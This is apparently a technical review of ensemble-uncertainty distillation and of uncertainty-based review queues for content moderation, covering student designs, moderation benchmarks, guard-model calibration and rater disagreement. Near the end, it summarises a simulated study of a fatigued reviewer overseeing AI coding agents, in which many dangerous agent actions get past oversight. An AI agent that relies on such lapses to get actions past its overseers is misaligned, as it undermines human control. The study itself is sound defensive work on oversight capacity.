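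The best μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the members' logits. For the coded slang, the five logits are −2.94, −2.94, 0, 2.94 and 2.94, so μ is 0 and σ is 2.63. For the ambiguous insult, μ is also 0, but σ is only 0.14. Knowledge uncertainty for the slang is 0.43 bits, the same as for the best-fitting Beta distribution and below the ensemble's 0.57.

With two classes, the change of distribution therefore helps little. With more classes, each logit has its own standard deviation, so the student can represent strong disagreement about cats and dogs with less spurious disagreement about trucks. But Lindqvist and colleagues treat the logits as independent, so their student can't represent that the ensemble members with high logits for "cat" are the ones with low logits for "dog".

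The student may overestimate the average harm probability for messages with very low scores. Suppose two members give a message harm probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001, for an average of 0.005. A normal distribution fitted to their logits has an average harm probability of about 0.010, because a symmetric spread in logits becomes a long upper tail in probabilities. The cost rule depends on the average harm probability, so an operator would have to recalibrate the student's scores before applying it.

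The student runs in one pass through the network. Calculating the uncertainties also requires random draws from the normal distribution, but these add very little computation. Lindqvist and colleagues distilled ensembles of ten networks on CIFAR-10 and tested the students on images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as added noise, at five strengths. In their plots, the student's calibration on corrupted images is comparable to the ensemble's, and its accuracy on ordinary images is slightly lower. They give exact figures only for tasks that involve predicting a quantity. On one of these, predicting wine quality, the student matched the ensemble's prediction error but was worse at ranking its own errors, scoring 0.58 to the ensemble's 0.50 on a measure where lower is better.

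### Intervals

*Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification*, from November 2025, describes a student that predicts the lowest and highest probability that any ensemble member gives to each class. These intervals define a credal set, the set of all probability distributions that fit inside them. Total uncertainty is the highest entropy in the set, data uncertainty is the lowest, and knowledge uncertainty is the difference between the two.

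For the coded slang, the interval runs from 0.05 to 0.95. The highest entropy in it is 1 bit, at 0.5, and the lowest is 0.29 bits, at either end. The difference, 0.71 bits, is the knowledge uncertainty. For the insult, the knowledge uncertainty is 0.007 bits. Unlike mutual information, this measure doesn't distinguish predictions spread evenly from 0 to 1 from predictions split between the two extremes. Both get 1 bit because they have the same interval.

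The student keeps the full range of the ensemble's predictions without assuming a shape for their distribution, but it loses how the members are distributed within that range. If four members agree and the fifth is far away, the interval is as wide as if all five were spread evenly across the same range.

For C classes, the network has 2C + 1 outputs: a single probability for each class, the width of each class's interval, and one weight that sets where each probability lies within its interval. The loss is the cross-entropy for the single probabilities plus the squared errors of the widths and the weight. With two classes, the weight is always one half, so the target probability is the midpoint of the interval rather than the members' average. If four members score a message at 0.01 and the fifth scores it at 0.07, the average is 0.022 and the midpoint is 0.04. The earlier cost rule would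 let the message through at the average but send it to a reviewer at the midpoint.

Softening the targets adds another distortion. The published procedure calculates the widths from the members' predictions at a temperature of 2.5. At that temperature, the interval for the coded slang runs from 0.24 to 0.76, with a width of 0.53 instead of 0.90, and knowledge uncertainty falls from 0.71 to about 0.21 bits. The student's values therefore don't describe the ensemble's actual range, though they may still rank messages well.

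The extra outputs barely slow the interval student, which took 2.26 seconds to process the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 2.22 seconds for a Dirichlet student and about 11 for the five-member ensemble. The main test was to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers. With knowledge uncertainty, the interval student had an AUROC of 93.6%, the Dirichlet student 90.9% and the ensemble 90.0%. The ensemble did better with total uncertainty, at 91.5%. Both students' results varied by more than two points between runs.

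The interval student's surprising advantage over its own teacher may come partly from the formulas, because the study calculated the ensemble's knowledge uncertainty as mutual information and the student's from intervals. The Dirichlet student was also a weak baseline in the second test, which used a larger network. Its accuracy was 80.4%, compared with 91.8% for the interval student. Calibration did not improve on the smaller network, where the expected calibration error was 6.7% for the interval student, 6.4% for a single network trained on labels and 1.5% for the ensemble.

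### A latent-factor model of the whole ensemble

All the students so far except the one with heads describe each input separately. Park and colleagues, whose method dates from October 2025, model the ensemble members as whole functions. In the simplest version, a member's logit for message x is

z(x) = μ(x) + φ₁(x)u₁ + … + φ_q(x)u_q.

The student network outputs the mean μ and q numbers φ, called factor loadings. The numbers u₁ to u_q come from a standard normal distribution and represent how ensemble members differ. Each draw of u creates an artificial ensemble member, which uses the same draw for every message.

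This preserves how members' scores on different messages vary together, which a Dirichlet student loses. Suppose two messages contain the same new code word, and every member that scores the first one high also scores the second one high. The members are then probably unsure about the same thing, and a reviewer's label for one message would help with both. A Dirichlet student outputs high disagreement for each message but doesn't show that the two are connected. The connection isn't needed to decide whether to defer a single message. It could help an operator choose a varied batch of messages to label, but the published tests don't include this use.

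Each real member's values of u are unknown during training, so the training method, expectation-maximisation, alternates between estimating them from the current student and training the student to fit the members' logits given those estimates. The outcome depends heavily on the starting point, so Park and colleagues add a preliminary phase that keeps the estimated values of u close to a normal distribution. They also advise recording the members' predictions on validation data, which the ensemble was not trained on. Running the finished student takes one pass, after which each artificial member needs only a few multiplications.

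The table compares the students on two sets of photographs, in percent. The "small networks" are separate students that each imitate one member.

| Model | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 calibration error | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher ensemble | 94.2 | 0.9 | 81.4 | 1.4 |
| Small networks | 92.9 | 3.9 | 79.3 | 12.9 |
| Shared body with heads | 93.2 | 4.2 | 77.4 | 12.7 |
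| Dirichlet with proxy target | 90.9 | 2.1 | 67.6 | 7.4 |
| Latent-factor | 93.4 | 2.8 | 79.7 | 9.5 |

The Dirichlet student had a lower calibration error on both datasets than Park and colleagues' student, although they describe theirs as consistently better than the others. But the Dirichlet student was much less accurate, by 12 points on CIFAR-100, so few operators would choose it on these results. The table reports only the quality of the average prediction, so it gives no direct evidence that the latent-factor student ranks inputs by disagreement as the ensemble does.

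### A network that is its own teacher

*Self-Distribution Distillation* (Fathullah and Gales, 2022) avoids training an ensemble. Its network calculates an input's features once, makes several noisy copies by multiplying them by random noise, and passes each copy through the final layer. The resulting predictions replace those of a teacher ensemble. The student's output is a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters come from passing the noise-free features through the same final layer.

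The loss has two parts. The first trains the noisy predictions on the true labels. The second penalises the KL divergence between the student's distribution and a Dirichlet distribution fitted to the noisy predictions, which are first softened by a temperature. After training, the noise is no longer needed, and the network has the same size and speed as an ordinary classifier. It takes 2.3 milliseconds per image, compared with 11.5 for a five-member ensemble.

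On CIFAR-100, an ordinary network reached 74.6% accuracy, the self-distilled one 75.7% and the ensemble 79.3%. Self-distillation improved calibration much more, reducing calibration error from 12.0% to 2.5%, compared with 1.4% for the ensemble. Fathullah and Gales could not include ordinary distribution distillation in the comparison because their networks were so confident on the training images that the method became unstable.

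The test with photographs of house numbers suggests caution about what the student's disagreement means. The self-distilled network detected them with an AUROC of 86.0% using total uncertainty, 87.7% using data uncertainty and 81.2% using knowledge uncertainty. An ordinary network reached 81.8% using total uncertainty. The method therefore helped, but not through knowledge uncertainty, which should signal unfamiliar inputs. The noise tests how sensitive one trained network is to small changes in its features, but it can't show what a network from another training run would have learned, which is the information that a separately trained ensemble adds.

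The basic version outputs a Dirichlet, so it loses whatever a Dirichlet cannot represent. Fathullah and Gales also trained ensembles of self-distilled networks and distilled them into two kinds of student. One predicted a single Dirichlet, and the other predicted a normal distribution over the logarithms of a Dirichlet's parameters, which retains differences between the members' Dirichlets. The second student had a lower calibration error, 1.4% compared with 3.2%, but its knowledge uncertainty was worse at detecting house numbers, with an AUROC of 74.5% compared with 87.6% for the single Dirichlet.

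### Fine-tuned language models

A language-model ensemble takes so much memory and computation that a student that needs less of both would be especially useful. Teams rarely train several such models from scratch and instead fine-tune one pretrained model several times, so the members have a common origin.

Park and colleagues tested this with four fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, as the teacher. The students were based on DistilRoBERTa, a smaller version of the same model. Each of the three tasks had two classes. In RTE, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, in MRPC whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in WiC whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. The table gives accuracy, then calibration error, in percent.

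| Model | RTE | MRPC | WiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher ensemble | 75.1 / 17.7 | 87.3 / 4.8 | 68.0 / 9.1 |
| Small networks | 67.2 / 13.1 | 83.1 / 9.8 | 65.0 / 16.7 |
| Shared body with heads | 62.8 / 23.3 | 82.2 / 11.8 | 65.1 / 26.3 |
| Latent-factor | 67.1 / 9.7 | 83.1 / 10.7 | 66.2 / 16.0 |

On every task, the latent-factor student was better calibrated than the student with heads, but separate small networks were about as accurate as the latent-factor student and had a lower calibration error on MRPC. Every student was less accurate than the teacher, by up to 12 points. The comparison did not include a Dirichlet student and again measured only the average prediction.

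### Estimating a large model's uncertainty with small drafts

In *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (February 2026), Park, Yeom and colleagues proposed using small models to estimate how uncertain a large one is. The idea comes from speculative decoding, which speeds up text generation by having a small draft model propose the next few words and the large model check them all at once.

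This method does not distil an ensemble into one student. It uses six draft models of three billion parameters each, plus a further model, the proxy, which learns the average prediction of several versions of an eight-billion-parameter model. For each word, the estimate of knowledge uncertainty is

disagreement among the drafts + KL(drafts' average ‖ proxy's prediction).

The second term can include the drafts' errors as if they were the large model's uncertainty. Suppose the proxy and all versions of the large model give a message a harm probability of 0.30, while all the drafts give it 0.10. The large model has no knowledge uncertainty and the drafts agree with each other, but the estimate is 0.17 bits. The method assumes that the drafts differ from the large model's average in much the same way as its own versions do.

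Park, Yeom and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They trained each draft on a separate part of the large model's answers. The table compares this with other ways of training the drafts. The error is the estimates' typical distance from the reference value of knowledge uncertainty, and a rank correlation of 1 means the estimates put all cases in the correct order.

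| Training of the drafts | Error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3266 | 0.8781 |
| GKD, an existing distillation method | 0.3107 | 0.8981 |
| MiniLLM, an existing distillation method | 0.3029 | 0.8994 |
| Different starting weights, all the data | 0.3166 | 0.9159 |
| Different starting weights, separate data | 0.3140 | 0.9175 |
| Separate data only (the proposed method) | 0.2036 | 0.9165 |

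The proposed method's error is 0.2036, about a third lower than the next best, 0.3029. According to the paper's text, it also has the highest rank correlation, but another variant scored negligibly higher (0.9175 compared with 0.9165).

Rank correlation matters to an operator who fills a fixed review budget by ranking cases on this score, while error matters to one who defers everything above a fixed number of bits. Inflated estimates do no harm to a ranked queue if their order is right, but estimates with low error can still be in the wrong order. If the reference values for three messages are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, estimates of 0.10, 0.26 and 0.24 are close but put the second message above the third, so a reviewer with time for one message gets the wrong one. The proposed method's lower error would therefore help an operator with a fixed threshold. An operator with a fixed budget would gain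 almost nothing from it, since the variant with different starting weights ranks just as well. Rank correlation is measured over the whole range of cases, though, and a budget of 1% depends only on the order near the top.

The experiment on wrong answers gave a similar result. Estimates from the trained drafts separated wrong answers from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.784, compared with 0.785 for untrained drafts. Training did reduce calibration error from 7.6% to 5.8%.

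The reference values are questionable because they come from three versions of one trained model, made by adding random noise to its weights. Separately trained models might disagree where these versions agree, and a mistake in the original model's training is likely to appear in all three.

The computational advantage would be smaller for a safety classifier than for a chatbot. Park, Yeom and colleagues call the extra computation negligible because the drafts may already be running to speed up generation. But a guard model that outputs only a label has little text to generate, so an operator would have no other reason to run drafts. Six three-billion-parameter drafts and the eight-billion-parameter proxy take about 3.3 times as much computation as one pass of the large model. Using one-billion-parameter drafts reduces this to about 1.8 times, and the AUROC for wrong answers falls only to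 0.778.

### What happens to a single teacher's uncertainty

In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (January 2026), Cui and Pei study distillation from one teacher instead of an ensemble. They separate the uncertainty in one student's predictions from the variation between students that learned from the same teacher.

In the classification experiments, the student learned only the teacher's top choice for each input, without its probabilities. On images of handwritten digits, the student's average entropy was still close to the teacher's, both for logistic regression and for a small neural network. The results were similar on four other standard datasets. This is weak evidence for content moderation because the tasks are small and the test inputs resemble the training data. Entropy also measures total uncertainty, and a single teacher provides no disagreement between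 models for the student to preserve. Even for total uncertainty, matching averages do not show that the student is uncertain about the same inputs as the teacher.

The results for language models were less reassuring. When DistilGPT2, a compressed version of the 2019 model GPT-2, was trained on one sampled GPT-2 answer per biomedical question, its answers varied less than its teacher's. In a later experiment, where all the students had the same training data and starting weights, their answers varied slightly more than the teacher's. Whether a student's answers vary less than its teacher's therefore seems to depend on the setup.

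For a guard model, it is better to record the probabilities of the label words than one sampled verdict. This is harder if the model writes out its reasoning first, because the final probabilities then depend on which reasoning it sampled. The operator could then sample several answers and average their probabilities. Cui and Pei found that training on several answers per question helped. With five answers, a measure of how closely the student's variation followed the teacher's rose from 0.07 to 0.14, or to 0.15 when the targets also accounted for the student's own variance. A model fine-tuned directly, without distillation, also scored 0.15.

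Small changes to DistilGPT2's starting weights also made students of the same teacher give noticeably different answers. If guard models behave the same way, retraining a student on the same ensemble predictions could change which messages reach reviewers. An operator could check this by training two students and comparing the messages each would defer.

None of the main experiments in these seven papers used a harm classifier. The three sentence tasks come closest, because fine-tuned language models sort text into two classes, but neither class is as rare as harmful messages usually are. A student with heads would be a simple first design. In a guard model with 32 layers that each require the same amount of computation, five heads could share the first 30 layers and each have its own copy of the last two, for a total of 40 layers and about 25% more computation than one model. The CIFAR-10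 result suggests that the heads might barely disagree, so the operator should compare their ranking with the full ensemble's on messages that neither was trained on, especially among the few that the review budget would cover.

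## Moderation experiments: choosing what people review

Several studies of content moderation limit how many cases people can review, which the image experiments did not. They usually simulate the reviewer, and then count the mistakes that remain. These studies test the final step, using an uncertainty score to choose what people review. None of them distils an ensemble into a student, and only the oldest includes an ensemble of separately trained networks.

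### A benchmark with a simulated moderator

In *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) trained versions of BERT, an early language model, to recognise toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages. They tested these classifiers on other Wikipedia comments, about 9.6% of which were toxic, and on a million comments from about 50 English-language news sites, about 2.5% of which were toxic. No real moderators took part. The researchers assumed a reviewer who labels every comment correctly, and varied how many comments that reviewer could check from 0.1% to 20% of the total.

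The experiments compared two ways of ordering the review queue. The toxicity queue, which is common practice, ranks comments by harm score p, highest first. The uncertainty queue ranks them by p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5, so it starts with the comments whose scores are closest to 0.5.

To compare queues, Kivlichan and colleagues use review efficiency, the share of reviewed comments that the model had wrong. It has a simple relation to the accuracy of the whole system. With a faultless reviewer, a comment ends up with the correct label either because the model was right or because the model was wrong and the reviewer saw the comment. These two cases can't overlap, so their probabilities add up:

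joint accuracy = P(model right) + P(model wrong and comment reviewed).

The last term is the share of comments reviewed times the probability that a reviewed comment was wrong, so

joint accuracy = model accuracy + review share × review efficiency.

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 comments and calls everything above 0.5 toxic.

| Harm score | Comments | Model's label | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
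| 0.9 to 1 | 20 | Toxic | 6 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 20 | Toxic | 12 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 20 | Harmless | 4 |
| Below 0.1 | 940 | Harmless | 8 |

The classifier makes 30 mistakes, so its accuracy is 97%. With time for 20 comments, a reviewer using the toxicity queue reads the top row and finds 6 mistakes, so review efficiency is 30% and joint accuracy is 97% + 0.02 × 30% = 97.6%. The uncertainty queue takes comments from both middle rows. If the scores and mistakes are spread evenly within each row, the reviewer reads 10 comments from each and finds 8 mistakes, so review efficiency is 40% and joint accuracy is 97.8%.

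### When the better queue changes

If reviewers have time for 40 comments, the toxicity queue becomes the better one. It covers the top two rows and contains 18 mistakes, while the uncertainty queue covers the middle two and contains 16. Long toxicity queues do well whenever the classifier makes many false alarms, because false alarms all have scores above 0.5.

Kivlichan and colleagues saw the same reversal and gave the same explanation. On news comments, with the standard cross-entropy loss, the toxicity queue became more efficient when people reviewed about 2% of comments. On Wikipedia comments, it gave higher joint accuracy once people reviewed more than about 10%. When the researchers trained the classifiers with focal loss, which puts less weight on easy examples, the two queues converged at 2% on news comments but did not cross.

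The reversal matters less if a missed harm is worse than a false alarm. In the example with 40 reviews, the toxicity queue corrects only false alarms and leaves all 12 misses. The uncertainty queue leaves 8 misses and 6 false alarms. With the losses used earlier, 20 for a miss and 1 for a wrong block, the total loss from the remaining mistakes is 240 under the toxicity queue and 166 under the uncertainty queue. Under the cost rule, reviews would instead be ranked by expected loss, a queue the benchmark did not include. With these losses, expected loss peaks near a score of 0.05.

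Accuracy also depends on the threshold for calling a comment toxic, so Kivlichan and colleagues prefer a joint AUROC, which counts reviewed comments as correct at every threshold. The uncertainty queue was consistently better by this measure. They put its advantage at about 0.01 in joint AUROC, about 0.05 in the corresponding area under the precision-recall curve, and more than 30 percentage points in review efficiency, presumably at small review shares. At every review share they tested on Wikipedia comments, changing the queue improved joint AUROC more than any change of model did.

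For an operator, this is the study's most useful result, since reordering a queue costs almost nothing. It is less certain on news comments, where focal loss alone raised a single model's AUROC from 0.780 to 0.801 before any human review. That increase is about twice the usual gain from the better queue, although the two figures are not strictly comparable.

### What a ten-member ensemble added

The benchmark included an ensemble of ten BERT models, the kind of teacher an operator would distil. The table compares it with the alternatives on news comments. All the models were trained with cross-entropy. The last two columns measure how well p(1 − p) ranks each model's mistakes above its correct answers.

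| Model | AUROC for toxicity | Finding its own mistakes: precision-recall area | Finding its own mistakes: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.7796 | 0.3581 | 0.9412 |
| Ten-member ensemble | 0.7849 | 0.3484 | 0.9420 |
| Dropout sampling | 0.7806 | 0.3707 | 0.9502 |
| SNGP | 0.7695 | 0.3660 | 0.9457 |
| Ten-member SNGP ensemble | 0.7749 | 0.3655 | 0.9463 |

The ensemble beat the single model at recognising toxic comments by half a point of AUROC. On Wikipedia comments, the gain was only 0.0004. On news comments, the ensemble was slightly worse at identifying its own mistakes by one measure and slightly better by the other. These results are averages over ten runs, but the differences are too small to strongly justify training ten models.

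A student would probably keep only part of this gain. The ImageNet students kept a little over a third of their ensemble's advantage in accuracy. If the same proportion held here, a student would reach an AUROC of about 0.7815, compared with 0.7796 for a model trained directly on the labels.

Two of the alternatives, dropout sampling and SNGP, were better at identifying their own errors. Dropout sampling runs one trained model ten times with random parts switched off and averages the results. It needs only one training run, but as many passes per comment as the ensemble. SNGP replaces the model's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, which is meant to make predictions less certain far from the training data. It runs as one model and needs no teacher, but it was slightly worse at recognising toxic comments.

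The experiment can't show what an ensemble's disagreement is worth, because the queue used only the average prediction. Let p̄ be the average of the members' predictions pₘ. Then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pₘ(1 − pₘ) + variance of pₘ.

The first term on the right corresponds to data uncertainty and the second to knowledge uncertainty. For the coded slang from the earlier example, the terms are 0.088 and 0.162. For the ambiguous insult, they are 0.249 and 0.001. Both pairs add up to 0.25, so the two messages get the same place in the queue. A mean-distilled student that matched the ensemble's average would produce the same queue. Kivlichan and colleagues had all ten predictions for every comment and could have ranked comments by variance alone, but they report no such test.

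The experiment measures the value of the ensemble's more accurate average. The ensemble combined with focal loss and the uncertainty queue gave the best joint AUROC on news comments, but most of the improvement came from the loss and the queue.

### Learning when a language model is wrong

An operator with labelled examples can also train a second model to predict the classifier's mistakes. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) does this for general-purpose language models used as moderators. Each language model answers a moderation question with one digit: 0 for no, 1 for yes, 2 if the evidence is inconclusive, and 3 if the policy's definition doesn't settle the case. A small linear model then estimates the probability that the answer is correct. Its inputs are the probabilities of the possible digits, the language model's stated confidence, and whether it chose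 2 or 3. If the estimate is below a threshold, the case goes to a person.

The experiments tested the method on 1,680 English texts, with one question per text and harm category, and on 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. The baselines were simple scores, such as the entropy of the answer or the probability of the most likely digit. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for telling correct answers from wrong ones.

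| Language model | Texts: best simple score | Texts: learned predictor | Videos: best simple score | Videos: learned predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 83.6 | 93.5 | 84.0 | 88.7 |
| GPT-4o | 90.5 | 90.6 | 85.0 | 84.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91.1 | 91.7 | 84.9 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 82.2 | 87.6 | 75.2 | 68.3 |

The learned predictor helped most where the simple scores were weak, on texts judged by the two less reliable models. On videos the results were mixed, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the predictor ranked mistakes clearly worse than a simple score did. This may be partly because the video experiments had only about 800 training examples.

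Bachar and colleagues, most of whom work at the moderation vendor Zefr, also report large savings. For GPT-4o mini on texts, they give a cost of $38 with the learned predictor, $132 with the best simple score and $127 with no review. But their formula adds the cost of each mistake that gets through and subtracts the cost of each mistake a reviewer catches, so catching a mistake lowers the total twice.

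The reported figures are enough to correct this. Without review, the test set's 150 mistakes cost $127 in total, or about $0.85 each. A review costs 64% as much, or $0.54, so the 148 cases the system sent to review cost about $80. The formula implies that about 100 of those cases were mistakes and that 50 mistakes got through. The total is therefore about $123, only $4 less than with no review. By the same calculation, the best simple score costs about $219, because it sent 331 cases to review and only about 103 were mistakes.

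Review efficiency explains these totals. Reviewing a case saves money only if the chance that the model is wrong exceeds the price of a review divided by the price of a mistake, which is 64% here. The learned predictor's review efficiency was 68%, just above that threshold, while the simple score's was 31%. The learned predictor is much better at choosing cases, but the assumed price of a review is so high that even good choices save little money. If a review cost a fifth as much as a mistake, the same choices would cost about $67 instead of $127.

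The digit probabilities were the most useful inputs for most models. Removing the stated confidence raised costs by roughly 5% to 15% on the paper's cost measure. The answers 2 and 3 also helped, and the operator can use them to decide what to do next. Bachar and colleagues would send cases with inconclusive evidence to senior reviewers and use cases with unclear definitions to revise the policy. They call uncertainty from unclear definitions epistemic, but it differs from the knowledge uncertainty that an ensemble measures, because more training data will not settle a case that the policy leaves open. An ensemble's spread could be another input to the linear model, which would learn its weight from reviewed cases.

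### How much review helps different moderators

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured the reliability of language-model moderators on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks. Each model either flagged an item or left it alone. Hu ranked items by the probability the model gave its chosen answer and assumed that people would review the items with the lowest probabilities. The table shows the result when people review 20% of items. The last two columns follow from Hu's error rates and the joint-accuracy formula.

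| Model | Error rate without review | Error rate among automated items | Review efficiency | Efficiency ÷ error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 39% | 2.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 36% | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 13.7% | 48% | 2.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 44% | 1.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 45% | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 59% | 1.3 |

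Llama-3.1-8B has the highest review efficiency but is the worst moderator. It is wrong so often that even randomly chosen reviews would have an efficiency of 46%. The last column corrects for this by showing how many times more mistakes the queue finds than random selection would. This advantage tends to be smaller for less accurate models, so the queue helps least with the models that most need review.

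Models with poor accuracy also failed in opposite ways. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items and missed 8% of harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of harmless items and missed 54% of harmful ones. Some of these tendencies depend on the format of the question. When Hu swapped the letters labeling the two answers, the main kind of error changed in 4 of 12 tests, all with Gemma-2-9B or OLMo-2-7B.

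About half the items are harmful, so the table's error rates would not hold on ordinary traffic. Gemma-2-9B flagged 27% of harmless items and missed 7.5% of harmful ones. If 1% of messages were harmful and these rates stayed the same, it would flag about 29 harmless messages for every harmful one it caught. Most of the models are also small and older, so the pattern across models is more informative than the individual figures.

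As a substitute for an ensemble, Hu also tested asking a single model the same question five times and measuring how often its answers agreed. For five of the six models, agreement was clearly worse at ranking mistakes than both the answer's probability and the model's stated confidence. The exception was OLMo-2-7B, for which agreement nearly tied with stated confidence but was still well behind the probability. For Gemma-2-9B, the area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) was 0.082 with the probability, 0.097 with stated confidence and 0.163 with agreement.

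One reason is that five answers to a two-way question can split in only three ways, so many items get the same score. Repeated answers also vary only through the random choice of words, so they mostly reproduce the model's own probability with added noise, whereas a separate training run might have learned something different about a code word. The result is evidence against repeated sampling, but it does not show that an ensemble's disagreement would do equally badly.

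### Calibration of guard models

A model can rank comments well and still be badly calibrated. The ensemble with the best joint AUROC on news comments had an expected calibration error of 20%, compared with 1.4% for the cross-entropy ensemble. An operator could use the first ensemble to rank a review queue, but would have to recalibrate it before applying a fixed threshold.

Guard models often have poor calibration too. Liu and colleagues tested nine of them on twelve public datasets. The lowest average calibration error of any model was 14.4% on users' prompts and 11.4% on chatbots' replies. Several models made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence.

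The standard way to reduce calibration error is to divide the logits by a temperature fitted on labelled data. In Hu's tests of general-purpose models, this cut the error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. Liu and colleagues found much smaller gains for guard models. The average error of WildGuard, one of the better-calibrated guards, fell only from 14.4% to 14.0% on prompts, and MD-Judge's error on replies rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. The results probably differ because of the data used to fit the temperature. Hu fitted it on half of the pooled items and tested it on the other half, while Liu and colleagues fitted it on one small dataset and applied it to all the others. Operators will therefore probably need to refit the temperature on recent labelled traffic.

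Liu and colleagues also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labeled data. It divides each label's probability by the probability the guard gives that label on a blank input. This improved prompt classification for most of the guards but raised WildGuard's error from 14.4% to 24.1%. WildGuard gives a single space a 99.5% chance of being safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by about 200 and turns a harm score of 0.01 into about 0.67. Under the earlier cost rule, the system would then block a message that it should let through.

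For a review queue, the most damaging mistakes are those the guard makes with high confidence. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measures the share of all examples that a guard gets wrong with confidence above 90%. Qwen3Guard, one of the strongest classifiers in the paper's comparison, had a substantially higher rate of these mistakes than the guard the paper proposes. An uncertainty queue with a 1% budget is unlikely to reach any of them. The overlooked threat in the earlier example is one such mistake.

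Guards that write out their reasoning before the verdict make this problem worse. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a guard that outputs only a label had a calibration error of 4.3%, and fitting a temperature reduced it to 1.5%. A reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall when the threshold was set to allow 1% false positives. Bachar and colleagues likewise found that asking for step-by-step reasoning raised confidence and harmed calibration.

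Similarly, if an ensemble had five reasoning guards that were all certain of their verdicts, knowledge uncertainty could take only three values, and thousands of messages would tie. An operator who wants a finely ranked queue should distil from guards that output a label directly, or average several sampled answers from each guard.

Better calibration can also reduce the number of cases that need review. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a small guard that decides a case itself only if its confidence exceeds a threshold chosen on development data. When trained with a loss that penalises miscalibration, it decided 73% to 78% of cases on three benchmarks of kinds absent from its training data. Without that loss, it scored well on the cases it decided but decided far fewer. Even with the loss, it deferred about a quarter of cases, so a platform that can have people review only 1% of cases would have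 to send most of the deferred cases to a stronger model.

### When human raters disagree

All these measures compare the model with a correct label, which usually summarises the opinions of several raters. The share of comments labelled toxic can depend heavily on how those opinions are combined. Kivlichan and colleagues count 2.5% of the news comments as toxic. Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, take the majority vote for the same collection and count 7.9%. The figures probably differ because the two studies required different levels of agreement among the raters.

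Villate-Castillo and colleagues treat disagreement among raters as a reason to send a comment to human review. They kept only comments with at least ten raters, which left about 316,000 for training and raised the toxic share to 38.5%. Their classifier is a compact version of BERT with two outputs. One predicts whether the majority would call a comment toxic, and the other predicts how strongly the raters would disagree, from 0 to 1. Conformal prediction, described earlier for labels, turns the first output into a set of plausible labels and the second into an interval.

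A comment goes to a moderator if the set contains both labels or if the interval is wider than a limit the moderator chooses. A lower limit sends more contested comments to review. The researchers report that training both outputs together works better than using separate models. However, the share of toxic comments in their sample is about five times that in the full collection, so it is unclear how much review the method would need on ordinary traffic.

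Raters can disagree about a comment when the networks agree, and vice versa. Raters may split evenly on the ambiguous insult, while all five networks, having learned from such splits, give it about 0.50. The networks disagree about the coded slang, but raters who know the slang would agree at once. Disagreement among raters mainly reflects data uncertainty, which an ensemble's knowledge uncertainty is meant to exclude. A team that wants to send both kinds of comment to review needs either two scores or a weighted combination of them.

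Reviewing contested comments may not make the labels more accurate, because a single reviewer will often be wrong about them, as with the ambiguous insult. Villate-Castillo and colleagues justify review differently, arguing that moderators know the platform's policies best and should make the final judgement on them.

### What reviewers' mistakes do to the gains

The joint-accuracy formula extends easily to reviewers who make mistakes. Let α be the review share, and let e be the reviewer's error rate on the comments in the queue. Reviewed comments now contribute α(1 − e) correct labels instead of α, so

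joint accuracy = model accuracy + α × (review efficiency − e).

Review improves accuracy only if the reviewer is wrong less often than the model on the same comments. High review efficiency is not enough, because the comments a model misclassifies may also be hard for a person to judge.

Reviewers' mistakes could reverse the main result of the Wikipedia experiment. In the example with 1,000 comments and 20 reviews, the uncertainty queue had an efficiency of 40% and the toxicity queue 30%. Suppose the reviewer is wrong about 25% of the comments with scores near 0.5 but only 5% of those with the highest scores. The uncertainty queue then adds 0.02 × (40% − 25%) = 0.3 percentage points of accuracy, and the toxicity queue adds 0.02 × (30% − 5%) = 0.5. None of these studies measured how moderators' error rates vary along a queue. Kivlichan and colleagues and Bachar and colleagues assume that review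 corrects every mistake.

Error rates may also rise with the length of the queue. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a tiring reviewer who approves or stops the actions of AI coding agents. The test set contained 125 actions, most of them deliberately difficult. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set capacity, after which each further review lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, the reviewer reaches that minimum at the 65th.

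With that capacity, 57% of dangerous actions went ahead when the system sent every action to the reviewer, and 42% did when it sent 64% of actions, the best share. With a capacity of 50, 39% went ahead under full review and 22% at the best share, which rose to 72%. Turan says this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about people. Still, the simulation shows that an operator can't judge a queue by its review efficiency alone, because each easy case added to it may make the reviewer less careful with the next.

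Turan also had a language model label the same actions as a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Agreement among the three, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Because the reviewers were simulated, this is only a hint of how much human reviewers might differ.

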